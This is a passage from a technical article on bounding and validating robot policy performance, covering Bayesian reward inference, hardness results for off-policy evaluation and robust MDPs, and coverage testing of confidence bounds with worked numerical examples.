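| Average rating, driving | 4.15 of 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

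The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. About 14% of the grid demonstrations and 8% of the driving demonstrations were suboptimal, so the method tolerated some real human error. The ratings do not measure how often the bound held.

This method still bounds policy loss, but the bound is slow to compute. The robot reruns the sampler after every new demonstration, which Trinh and colleagues name as a limitation. If each run required 10,000 solutions, six demonstrations would require 60,000.

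They also offer a stopping rule based on percentage improvement over a baseline policy. The rule needs only the returns of two known policies, so an engineer could in principle combine it with Bayesian REX. The percentage is meaningful only if the baseline's return is positive under the sampled rewards.

### Training a policy against the posterior

An engineer can also use the sampled rewards to train a more cautious policy. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances a policy's average return over the posterior against its conditional value at risk, which is the average return under the least favourable share of rewards. The objective is

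$$\lambda\,\mathrm{E}[V^\pi_R]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}[V^\pi_R],$$

where λ sets the balance. In the mug example, the average over the worse half of the sampled rewards is 0.35 for the fast policy and 0.56 for the careful one. With λ at 1, the fast policy is better, by 0.70 to 0.67. With λ at 0.5, the careful policy is better, by 0.62 to 0.53.

The original method solves a linear program and is limited to discrete tasks with known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends it to continuous tasks. At each training step, the new method scores the same runs under every sampled reward, finds the rewards under which the policy does worst, and gives them extra weight in the next update. This takes more arithmetic but no extra runs. The method optimises the conditional value at risk partly because optimising the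 value at risk is NP-hard.

In one simulated task, a robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border, and Bayesian REX inferred the rewards from three preferences. The cautious policy collected 8.4 pieces per run and spent 0.1 steps in the border. A policy trained on the average sampled reward collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of λ they tried, which favours their method. Training became unstable when λ was close to 0.

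The method optimises a measure of risk but does not certify a bound. An engineer can still compute a posterior quantile for the finished policy, preferably from fresh samples, because the policy may be overfitted to those used in training. Fresh samples would not correct a missing feature or a wrong preference.

### Inferring action values directly

Preference labels are not the only way to avoid the solver. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep ordinary demonstrations and the softmax model but infer the best action values Q* first. Computing the reward from these values takes one step:

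$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathrm{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

If an action's value is 0.90, the best value at the next step is 0.95 and gamma is 0.99, the reward for the action is about −0.04. Computing action values from rewards instead would require solving the task.

The QVIRL method trains a neural network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each action value, along with the correlations between values. Training makes the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. This approach, called variational inference, replaces sampling with optimisation. QVIRL is faster than sampling, but it assumes that the action values follow a normal distribution and approximates the maximum in the formula.

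On 100 random grids, the 90% posterior intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states for QVIRL, 88.8% for ValueWalk (a slower MCMC method) and 52.1% for AVRIL (an earlier variational method that learns only one estimate of each action value). Modelling the uncertainty in the action values therefore made the intervals much more reliable.

A performance bound depends on the tail of the posterior, where QVIRL was less accurate than ValueWalk. The researchers used each method to train a policy for the worst 10% of plausible rewards, then scored both policies under ValueWalk's posterior. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward, the policy trained with ValueWalk scored 62.1 and the one trained with QVIRL scored 49.7.

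QVIRL also learned two Atari games directly from images, using 20 demonstrations for each. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns no distribution over rewards. In a simulated lunar lander, choosing demonstrations by value at risk under QVIRL's posterior worked much better than choosing them at random. Bajgar and colleagues did not test how often a bound on a policy's return would hold, so QVIRL currently provides an uncertainty estimate rather than a validated bound.

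The experiments with Bayesian REX, demonstration sufficiency, cautious training and QVIRL all took place in games, simulations or online interfaces. Bajgar and colleagues observe that inverse reinforcement learning has been used in real settings, including vehicles in heavy traffic, but that these systems generally learn a single reward function. Without a distribution over rewards, an engineer has no posterior quantile to report as a bound.

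## Whether a tighter or cheaper bound is possible

When a bound is too loose or too slow to compute, sometimes no better method exists. Some theorems show that a log contains too little information for a tighter bound, however much computation a program uses. Others show that the log contains enough information, but no fast program can always extract it. All these theorems rely on assumptions, and a better bound may still be possible for a task that violates one of them.

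### Limits that no computation removes

Jiang and Li, in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how precise off-policy evaluation can be. Their theorem assumes discrete actions and observations, no discounting, a reward only at the end, and no two histories that lead to the same state. The mug task comes close to this if the state is everything the camera has recorded, because no two recordings are identical. For n logged runs of T steps, the variance of any unbiased estimate is then at least

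$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathrm{E}\big[w_{t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t\,V(s_t)\big].$$

Here w is the importance weight of the actions so far (1 before the first action), and V(s) is the new policy's expected return from state s. The inner variance measures how much that value can still vary by chance at step t, given everything before it. The doubly robust estimate reaches this floor if its predicted returns are exactly right.

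Suppose the new policy in the 20-step coin-flip example, which always chooses the first command, succeeds half the time, and chance decides the outcome at the last step. The sum is then 2²⁰ × 0.25, or about 262,000, so a standard error of 0.1 requires at least 26 million runs.

An engineer can also use the formula to check whether a better estimator is worth looking for. In the grasping example, the robot grasped the handle in half the logged runs (squared weight 3.24, outcome variance 0.09) and the rim in the other half (squared weight 0.04, outcome variance 0.25). The product of squared weight and variance averages 0.15 across the runs, so 500 runs give a standard error of at least 0.017. With a normal approximation, the best lower bound to hope for is about 0.83, which the bootstrap with self-normalised weights already achieved. Hoeffding's bound of 0.76 could still improve, because its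 looseness comes from the inequality and not from the logged data.

The theorem covers only unbiased estimates, so it leaves open whether a biased one could need far fewer runs. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) gives an example in which even a biased estimator cannot use far fewer runs. An agent moves along a corridor with two lanes that look identical to it. At each step it can continue in its lane or pass through one of two gates, each of which puts it in a particular lane. A run ends in success with probability 0.25 in one lane and 0.75 in the other. The only unknown is which lane the agent enters if its first action is to continue.

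The new policy always continues, so its success rate is either 0.25 or 0.75. The old policy often passes through gates, and each gate erases the effect of the first step. A logged run is therefore informative only if the old policy continued every time, which for 24 steps happens about once in 22,000 runs. Yet the log has good coverage by the usual measures, because the old policy gives every action a probability of at least one sixth, and after the first step the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time.

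Jajoo proves that estimating the success rate to within 1/8 takes a number of runs that grows as (3/2)ᵀ, even if a program has unlimited computing time and is given both candidate models and both policies. The best estimator discards the runs that passed through a gate and counts successes and failures in the rest, so more computation can't reduce the number of runs needed.

| Data | Runs needed for 90% confidence |
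|---|---|
| Old policy's logs, 4 steps | 43 |
| Old policy's logs, 12 steps | 1,110 |
| Old policy's logs, 24 steps | 143,982 |
| Logs with the lane visible at the second step, any length | 4 |
| Fresh runs of the new policy, any length | 7 |

The same argument limits confidence bounds. If each log contains 1,000 runs of 24 steps, about 96% of logs have no informative run and look the same whatever the true success rate. When the true rate is 0.25, a valid 95% lower bound must be at most 0.25 in at least 95% of logs. The bound must therefore be at most 0.25 in over 90% of logs even when the true rate is 0.75.

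Jajoo's paper is a single-author preprint. Jajoo developed the argument with help from ChatGPT and reports verifying the main proofs in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

### Structure that makes the logs more informative

The exponential growth can disappear when different histories lead to the same state. For such tasks, Jiang and Li prove a second version of their theorem that replaces the weight of the whole history with the ratio of the two policies' visits to each state-action pair, which CoinDICE also estimates. If the arm in the coin-flip example passes through the same states whatever it did earlier, the sum falls from 262,000 to 0.5, and 50 runs are enough for a standard error of 0.1.

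This works only if the state contains everything that affects the future and the robot can observe it. A sensor that shows how firmly the gripper holds the mug could therefore help more than a larger log or a better estimator, much as seeing the lane does in Jajoo's corridor.

A known model of the task also helps. If the engineer knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards, a modified doubly robust estimate can subtract the variation that random transitions cause. Jiang and Li show that using an estimated model instead adds a bias of at most

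$$\epsilon\,V_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t,$$

where ε is the largest total error in the transition probabilities for any state and action, and V_max is the largest predicted return. For 100 steps without discounting and returns of at most 1, an error of 0.001 allows a bias of 0.1. In a simulator built from a charity's mailing records, with 22-step runs and an almost perfect transition model, this estimate was the most accurate in every comparison.

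Assumptions about value functions can also help, but only if they are strong enough. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) compares several of these assumptions for logs that consist of complete runs and cover every state and action that any policy could reach.

| What the engineer assumes | Logged runs needed in the worst case |
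|---|---|
| The chosen class contains the new policy's value function | exponential in the number of steps |
| The chosen class contains every policy's value function | grows with the number of states |
| Every policy's value function is linear in d known features, and the old policy is known | polynomial in the number of steps and in d |

The first result is due to Jia and colleagues. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their example, in which the old policy takes the new policy's action with probability 1/T² at each step and evaluation takes on the order of 2ᵀ samples. Kernel Bellman bounds, which need only this first assumption, remain valid in such tasks, but their intervals can stay wide until the logged dataset is exponentially large.

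The proof of the second result, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses runs of only three steps. The number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, so a task with 10¹⁸ states could need on the order of a million samples.

Even the polynomial guarantee is far from practical. Up to constants and logarithms, Tkachuk and colleagues require

$$\frac{C_0^5\,T^7\,d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

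runs for an error of ε, where C₀ is the largest factor by which any policy could visit a state-action pair more often than the old one did. With C₀ = 2, 100 steps, eight features and an error of 0.1, this is about 10²⁰ runs. It is an upper limit from a proof, so the method may need far fewer runs, but the theorem gives an engineer no usable number.

### Limits that no data remove

Even if a log narrows the set of plausible models, the new policy's worst return over that set can be hard to compute. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved this in 2013 for sets that couple different states. As *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) states the theorem, deciding whether a given policy's worst-case return exceeds a given value is strongly NP-hard, even if linear constraints define the set. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the worst-case return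 to arbitrary precision in time polynomial in the problem size and the number of digits required.

The proof turns a puzzle made of yes-or-no choices into a robot task. Each choice becomes an unknown transition probability x, where 0 means no and 1 means yes. Linear constraints encode the puzzle's rules, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 means that the first two answers cannot both be yes. A very large reward discourages values between 0 and 1. For instance, if the robot collects it with probability x(1 − x), the return is lowest when x is exactly 0 or 1. Smaller rewards encode the penalty for each yes, so the lowest return corresponds to the solution with the smallest total penalty. A program that finds the worst case quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, even though 100 choices allow about 10³⁰ combinations.

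The hard case in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has a single action in every state, so only one policy is possible and the difficulty lies entirely in certifying it.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that the problem can remain hard even with very simple coupling. In a factor model, a few unknown distributions determine all the transitions. With one factor, the next state always follows the same unknown distribution, whatever the robot does. If the reward depends on the current and next states, the expected return contains products of the unknown probabilities. Minimising it can be as hard as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other, which is NP-hard. If the reward depends only on the current state, the products disappear and the one-factor problem is easy. Grand-Clément credits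 ChatGPT with finding the new NP-hardness proofs in these lecture notes.

Delage and Mannor showed in 2010 that finding the policy with the best percentile of return over uncertain models is NP-hard in general. Estimating the percentile for a given policy is much easier, because a program can draw models from a posterior, evaluate the policy in each and sort the returns, as the value-at-risk bounds do with reward functions.

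NP-hardness also doesn't prevent an engineer from computing a looser valid bound. In the example of the sticky finger pads, the rectangular set gave a bound of 0.56, while the true worst case was 0.71. The engineer can split the range of the stickiness x, compute the simple bound on each part and keep the lowest:

| Parts | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.638 |
| 4 | 0.675 |
| 8 | 0.694 |
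| Exact worst case | 0.713 |

Every row is valid, so the program can stop at any time. But with ten unknowns, splitting each range into eight parts produces about a billion combinations.

More data don't make the exact calculation easier in general, but they can make it unnecessary. If a larger log narrows the range of x to ±0.01, the simple bound is 0.706 and the exact worst case is 0.722. The difference shrinks from 0.15 to less than 0.02, so no splitting is needed.

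### Exchanging computation for a better guarantee

For some problems, researchers have proved limits on what efficient algorithms can do and shown how extra computation partly overcomes these limits. The clearest example, from imitation learning, is about learning a good policy rather than certifying a given one.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when no available policy can match the expert exactly. An operator may remember that the mug slipped earlier, for example, while the policy sees only the current image. The researchers compare the runs that two policies produce using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the policies behave identically. Up to constant factors, a learning method guarantees

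$$D^2(\text{learned},\text{expert})\;\le\;C\,\min_{\pi}D^2(\pi,\text{expert})+\text{sampling error}.$$

The factor C measures how much the method amplifies the unavoidable error. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the learned policy's return falls short of the expert's by at most about √C times the best available policy's distance from the expert, plus sampling error.

| Method | C for runs of T steps | Computation |
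|---|---|---|
| ρ-estimator | constant | impractical for large classes of policies |
| Behaviour cloning with cross-validation | proportional to T | efficient |
| Learning in blocks of K steps, with two actions | proportional to T/K | grows exponentially with K |

The ρ-estimator compares each policy with every rival over complete runs and keeps the one whose strongest rival beats it by the smallest margin. Behaviour cloning chooses the policy that makes the demonstrated actions most probable, one step at a time. If the best available policy is at a distance of 0.01 and a run has 100 steps, the shortfall is at most about 0.01 for the ρ-estimator and 0.1 for behaviour cloning, ignoring constants and sampling error. Learning in blocks of four steps would reduce the limit for behaviour cloning to about 0.05.

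Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method which fits the policy one step at a time can have an error amplification factor C proportional to T, even with unlimited demonstrations. The example in their proof has an unavoidable error of only 2⁻ᵀ, so it does not show that the amplification is this large in ordinary tasks.

A second theorem covers all efficient algorithms for a simple class of policies, in which a softmax of linear features chooses between two actions. It assumes that learning parities with noise is hard, an assumption that some cryptography also relies on. The task is to find which bits of a string determine whether a label is odd or even, when some labels are wrong. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep C constant, or even make it grow more slowly than every power of the problem's size. The theorem does not rule out an efficient method with C near √T,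 which would be 10 for a 100-step run.

For two actions, the block method can reduce C by using more computation. But the number of demonstrations its guarantee requires also grows exponentially with the block length.

### Finding a good policy and certifying one

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, found a sharper separation between the data and the computation needed to learn a policy. They study tasks with deterministic transitions, two actions and optimal value functions that are linear in d known features. Earlier work had shown that polynomially many samples are enough to find a good policy. Kane and colleagues prove that, unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the best in time polynomial in d with an error probability of 1/10. Most complexity theorists consider NP = RP very unlikely.

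The proof builds a task from a logical formula that has at most one solution. Each state is an assignment of true or false to the formula's variables. The program receives a clause that the current assignment violates, and each of three actions flips one of the clause's three variables. At least one flip brings the assignment closer to the solution, and reaching the solution earns a large reward. A good policy therefore solves the formula. Replacing each three-way choice with two two-way choices extends the result to two actions.

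A follow-up paper, *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023), strengthens this limit. It shows that the time required is exponential in the number of features and steps, under the stronger assumption that even randomised algorithms need exponential time to solve such formulas.

Neither result prevents an engineer from bounding the return of an existing policy. In the formula task, a single run of a deterministic policy shows whether it reaches a solution. Bounding the policy's loss can be much harder, because it requires knowing how well the best policy would do. If the policy doesn't reach a solution, the engineer still has to find out whether one exists.

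The hardness also depends on assuming only that the optimal value functions are linear. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) instead assumes that every policy's action values are linear in the features, and gives a computationally efficient algorithm for deterministic transitions. It describes the gap between sample efficiency and computational efficiency under this assumption as "largely unexplored", so the lack of a known fast method for stochastic transitions is not evidence that none exists.

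### Costs that a new method removed

Some trade-offs between tightness and computation come from the method rather than the problem. The tail-cutting bound on logged runs and Feng and colleagues' second kernel bound were both tighter without extra computation.

Rohatgi and colleagues removed a similar penalty from behaviour cloning. With the ordinary method, C can grow in proportion to 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence. To remove this factor, they divide the demonstrations into parts, train one policy on each part in the first half, and use the other half to choose among these policies with the ρ-estimator. At 95% confidence, about eight parts are enough, which leaves four policies to compare. The ρ-estimator is impractical for a large class of policies but fast for four.

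Other demands on data or computation can be avoided only if the engineer bounds a different quantity or uses different data. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, for example, requires preferences and bounds the return instead of the policy loss. In Jajoo's 24-step corridor, seven runs of the new policy replace 143,982 logged runs. At two minutes a run, that would take 14 minutes of robot time instead of 200 days.

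## Testing a bound before relying on it

A bound stated at 95% confidence can fail far more than 5% of the time. This can happen because the method is only approximate, the program has a bug or stops too soon, the trials depend on one another, or the engineer reported the best of many results. An engineer can check for signs of most of these problems before relying on the bound.

### Measuring coverage where the truth is known

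Nobody can check a single bound for the real arm, because its true success rate is unknown. In a simulator, the engineer can find the true value and test the whole procedure against it:

1. Build a simulated version of the task and run the new policy often enough to pin down its expected return. Hanna and colleagues used a million runs.
2. Generate a data set like the one the real robot will supply, such as 500 runs of the old policy.
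3. Compute the bound exactly as for the real data, including any model fitting or choice of threshold.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with fresh data, and count how often the lower bound exceeds the true value.

The count is itself uncertain. If the bound fails with probability p, the failure rate measured over m repetitions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

At a true error rate of 5%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1.1 percentage points for 400 repetitions and 2.2 for 100. If the bound works as stated, ten or more failures in 100 repetitions, or 29 or more in 400, happen only about 3% of the time, so counts this high suggest that the bound fails more often than it should. If the true error rate is 10%, twice what the engineer asked for, an experiment with 100 repetitions reaches ten failures only 55% of the time, while one with 400 reaches 29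 about 97% of the time.

The Clopper-Pearson calculation applies here too, so 59 repetitions without a violation establish coverage of at least 95% on that simulated task, just as 59 trials without a failure establish a success rate of at least 0.95.

A coverage experiment should also report tightness, as Brown and Niekum did for their 200 grid worlds, because a vacuous bound never fails. Recording the size of the violations also helps, since a lower bound that is occasionally too high by 0.01 is much less dangerous than one occasionally too high by 0.30.

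### How often off-policy intervals hold

Published coverage experiments give an engineer some idea of which methods to distrust. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, compares three bootstraps on a grid where an agent walks beside a cliff. A fall costs 50 points and every other move costs 1. The model-based version generates new runs from a fitted table of transitions, the episode version resamples complete runs, and the transition version resamples single steps. The table gives the coverage of two-sided 95% intervals over 100 simulated logs, with the average width in brackets:

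| Logged runs | Model-based | Episodes | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.72 (687) | 0.93 (944) | 0.99 (2,370) |
| 100 | 0.86 (96) | 0.99 (67) | 1.00 (264) |
| 200 | 0.88 (5.6) | 0.94 (5.6) | 0.90 (5.5) |
| 500 | 0.95 (3.5) | 0.93 (3.5) | 0.95 (3.5) |
| 1,000 | 0.94 (2.5) | 0.94 (2.5) | 0.95 (2.5) |

With 50 runs, the model-based intervals fell short of their stated coverage by 23 points, far more than chance could explain. The transition bootstrap had excellent coverage, but its intervals were more than 900 times as wide as they were with 1,000 runs. The paper's claim that the model-based method gives much shorter intervals on this task is true at the 95% level only with 50 runs, where the intervals often missed the true value. With 100 runs, they were wider on average than the episode bootstrap's and still contained the true value less often. The method did better on a simpler task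 with two states, where 100 runs gave intervals 11% narrower than the episode bootstrap's at about the same coverage.

The intervals average 687 in width even though so many of them miss, probably because a few enormous ones raise the average. The median width would be more informative, and Dai and colleagues report it for CoinDICE. The table also doesn't show which end of the interval failed. For an engineer who needs a lower bound, a miss matters only if the lower end was too high.

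*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests far more intervals on a problem outside robotics, choosing which k candidates receive a resource. With 2,160 intervals per method, bootstrap intervals at a stated 95% had these results:

| Estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Fitted model alone | 0.89 |
| Doubly robust | 0.95 |
| Importance weights | 0.96 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.98 |

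The intervals from the fitted model contained the true value less often than stated because the bootstrap kept the model fixed, ignoring how much it would change with new data. The doubly robust intervals also kept the model fixed, but they contained the true value as often as stated. This supports Hanna and colleagues' shortcut of reusing one model in every resample of their doubly robust variant. Importance weighting was not always reliable either, since its coverage dropped to 0.89 in one of the harder settings.

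Intervals based on normal approximations also cover the true value less often than stated. In *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (2019), which concerns tasks with one decision per run, 2,400 such intervals with a stated coverage of 95% had actual coverage between 90.0% and 92.3%. A Clopper-Pearson interval on rescaled weighted rewards covered the true value more often than required and was wider. In the same paper's simulations, an interval that reweights the data in the least favourable direction, as CoinDICE does, was narrow and kept its stated coverage.

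Small logs cause much of the shortfall in coverage. The intervals in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) could be too optimistic with up to about 200 logged runs, and *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) found that coverage approached the stated level as runs were added. In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) guarantee correct bootstrap intervals only when the log is large enough and covers the new policy's behaviour well enough, and acknowledge that real data often fail these conditions. A large difference between the policies also lowers coverage. In *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the coverage of a bootstrap interval for single runs fell quickly as the new policy moved away from the old one.

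More data make a bound less reliable when the log omits something that influenced both the actions and the outcomes. Suppose an operator grasps wet mugs by the handle, but the log does not record which mugs were wet. A larger log then narrows the interval around the wrong value. In simulations with such hidden factors in *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022), standard intervals missed their stated coverage when the data set was large. On a real data set, a standard method estimated the difference between two policies at −0.96, while the paper's method estimated it at 0.63. If coverage falls as the simulated logs grow, the engineer should look for bias rather than collect more runs.

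None of these intervals came from a physical robot. The benchmarks can show that a method fails under easy conditions, but an engineer still needs a coverage experiment that matches the robot's own log size, run length and policies.

### Checking the sampler

A Bayesian bound can fail because the sampler has not explored the posterior, even if the method is sound. Markov chain Monte Carlo changes the reward weights only slightly at each step, so nearby samples resemble each other. This resemblance is called autocorrelation. With N samples and a correlation of ρ_k between samples k places apart, the effective sample size is

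$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k}.$$

It is the number of independent samples that would estimate an average equally well. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor r with each place, the formula becomes N(1 − r)/(1 + r). For the 495 samples that Brown and Niekum kept, it gives:

| Correlation between neighbouring kept samples | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 495 |
| 0.5 | 165 |
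| 0.8 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 26 |

For a value-at-risk bound, the engineer should compute the correlation on a yes-or-no record of whether each sampled loss exceeds the reported quantile, because the tail can mix at a different rate from the average. If neighbouring entries in this record have a correlation of 0.8, the 478th smallest loss has less than a two-thirds chance of reaching the true 0.95 quantile, compared with 94% for independent samples.

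Brown and Niekum kept only every twentieth step to avoid autocorrelation, but report neither an effective sample size nor a second chain. Their sampler shifts pairs of weights by 0.01 in random directions. With eight features, one weight typically moves by between 0.1 and 0.2 over 20 steps if the sampler accepts every step, and by less if it rejects some. This is a substantial move compared with the average weight size of 0.125, but the kept samples could still be noticeably correlated. The bounds held often enough in the 200 grids that the correlation probably had little effect there, but the effect could be larger on a task with more features.

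Running several chains from very different starting weights can reveal a problem that would not show up in one chain. Suppose four chains give 0.95 quantiles of 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 2.3. The fourth may have reached a group of plausible rewards that the others missed, so the engineer should run all four for longer instead of averaging their quantiles. The standard R-hat statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when the chains agree, and a common rule is to treat values above 1.01 as a warning. Agreement does not prove that the chains have covered every plausible region, since they can all miss the same one.

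Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues described in 2018, tests the whole program, including the likelihood code:

1. Draw a set of reward weights from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations from the assumed demonstrator model under those weights.
3. Run the sampler on the demonstrations and keep 99 nearly independent samples.
4. Compute the evaluation policy's loss under the true weights and under each sample, and record the true loss's position among the 100 values.
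5. Repeat a few hundred times.

If the program is correct, the true loss is equally likely to land in any position. If the true losses cluster near the top, the program underestimates the loss. If they cluster at both ends, the sampled posterior is too narrow. For a 0.95 bound, the true loss should land among the top five positions in about 5% of repetitions.

Each repetition needs a complete run of the sampler. Two hundred repetitions of 10,000 steps require solving the task two million times, which takes under six hours if each solution takes a hundredth of a second. For Bayesian REX, 200 chains of 200,000 steps would take about 33 hours on a laptop at the published speed. If a task takes an hour to solve, the engineer can run the test only on a smaller task with the same code. The test also assumes that the prior and the demonstrator model are correct, so it cannot detect a real operator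 who behaves differently from the model.

### Checking the optimiser

An off-policy bound defined as the lowest return consistent with the log can come out too high if the solver stops early. CoinDICE searches for a saddle point, minimizing over one set of variables while maximizing over another. Dai and colleagues warn that the method's coverage will be inexact if the solver finds the optimum only approximately.

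The example of the sticky finger pads shows how this can happen without an error message. The arm's success rate was 0.7225 − x², where the stickiness x lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Many solvers follow the slope downhill and stop where it is zero. If such a solver starts at x = 0, where the slope is already zero, it stops immediately and returns 0.7225. The true minimum is 0.7125, at either end of the range.

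Starting the solver from several points would reveal this error, because a start at x = 0.01 leads to the lower value. If different starts give different results, even the lowest may be too high. It is safer to also compute a lower bound, a number that cannot exceed the true minimum. Splitting the range into eight parts gave a valid lower bound of 0.694, so the true minimum lies between 0.694 and the solver's 0.7225. The engineer should report 0.694, which better optimisation could raise by at most about 0.03. For convex problems, many standard solvers compute both numbers automatically, and the difference between them is called the duality gap.

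### Trials that share a setup

Trials in the same session can be correlated even when the session doesn't fully determine their outcomes. If the 50 mug trials come from five sessions of ten and results within a session have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 26 independent trials. At a correlation of 0.3, that number falls to about 14. Spreading the 50 trials over 25 sessions of two would raise it to about 38 at the same correlation, but would require setting up the table 20 more times.

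Comparing the sessions can reveal the problem. If they had 10, 10, 9, 8 and 3 successes, seven of the ten failures fell in one session. Shuffling the results would put that many failures in a single session less than once in 1,000 attempts. The engineer should then treat each session's average as one score. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which a robot does a series of jobs without a reset, recommends the same approach because each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left. It also warns that statistical corrections for such grouping can be unreliable with few runs.

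*RoboChallenge* (2025), a service that tests policies on real robots, reports that the tester can change the measured success rate from 0% to 100% with the same props, task and model. Some testers adjusted where they placed the objects after seeing earlier results, and found spots where the policy worked well. This makes later trials depend on earlier ones and biases the result upward. The service now has testers move the objects until the camera view matches a reference image.

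Robots of the same model also differ. In *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (2023), the position error had a standard deviation of 1.3 cm over nine runs of one driving program on the same small robot car, and runs on three such cars varied more. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested each policy 60 times on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. If the 120 trials are independent, they give a Hoeffding margin of 0.11 for those two robots. A bound for every robot of that model would have to treat each robot as one observation, which raises the margin to 0.87.

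### Conditions that change during or after the test

Test conditions can change within hours. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) ran one policy through nine blocks of 50 drawer-opening trials over about 11 hours. Success rates in the first seven blocks stayed within 10 percentage points, a variation that chance alone could produce. After about eight hours the success rate dropped, which the researchers attributed to overheating motors. They now pause for 20 minutes every six hours. A bound on the success rate computed from the first 350 trials would have been valid for a cool arm but could have been too high for one that runs all day.

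The bound also depends on how trials are counted and scored. When harsh contact caused a motor to fail, the system repeated the trial and excluded the failed one. If the policy's own movements caused the contact, a bound computed from the remaining trials overstates the policy's performance. In a separate check of 50 trials, Zhou and colleagues found three that the system had wrongly scored as successes. If 45 of 50 trials were scored as successes, correcting three such errors would lower the Clopper-Pearson bound from 0.80 to 0.73.

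Objects and cameras can also change during testing. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a carton and some velcro wore down, and on one robot station the front camera was misaligned for every policy except one. *Mulligan* (2026) compares success rates only within a round of tests, because conditions can drift from day to day. For one cable-routing task, it instead tests all 15 policies together at the end, from the same set of starting positions.

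Alternating between policies protects a comparison from drift in test conditions. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) runs every policy from one starting position, in random order and without telling the operator which policy is running, before moving to the next position. A dimmer lamp or a worn gripper then affects all the policies about equally. But each policy's success rate still depends on the lamp and the gripper, so alternation does not protect a bound on that rate.

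After deployment, the engineer can repeat a few trials at regular intervals. If the mug arm still succeeds 80% of the time, it has about a 3% chance of succeeding in five or fewer of ten trials. A result that poor is a reason to stop using the old bound until a full test provides a new one.

### Choosing among policies

Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies with 50 trials each and keeps the one with the highest lower bound on its success rate. If every policy has a true success rate of 0.80, there is a 63% chance that at least one reaches 45 successes. A policy with 45 successes would have a Clopper-Pearson bound slightly above 0.80, which would be false. Simulating only one policy at a time would not reveal this problem, so the coverage experiment has to include the selection.

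As with planned checks during a test, the simplest correction is to divide the permitted error, here by the number of policies. For 20 policies, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and all 20 bounds then hold together with at least 95% probability. With 50 trials each, Hoeffding's margin grows from about 0.17 to 0.24:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(20/0.05)}{100}}\approx0.24.$$

For 45 successes, the Clopper-Pearson bound falls from 0.80 to 0.73. The correction grows slowly with the number of policies, and even 1,000 would raise the Hoeffding margin only to 0.31. The same rule applies when an engineer computes three kinds of bound on one data set and reports the highest.

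New trials are often a better solution. Testing all 20 policies takes 1,000 trials, or about 33 hours at two minutes each. Another 50 trials of the selected policy take an hour and forty minutes and need no correction, because the engineer chose the policy before running them. New trials are also the only practical solution when a training program has searched through too many policies to count.

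A posterior quantile needs no correction for the number of policies if the prior and the demonstrator model are right. But an engineer who chose the policy using the sampled rewards should draw new samples before computing the final bound.
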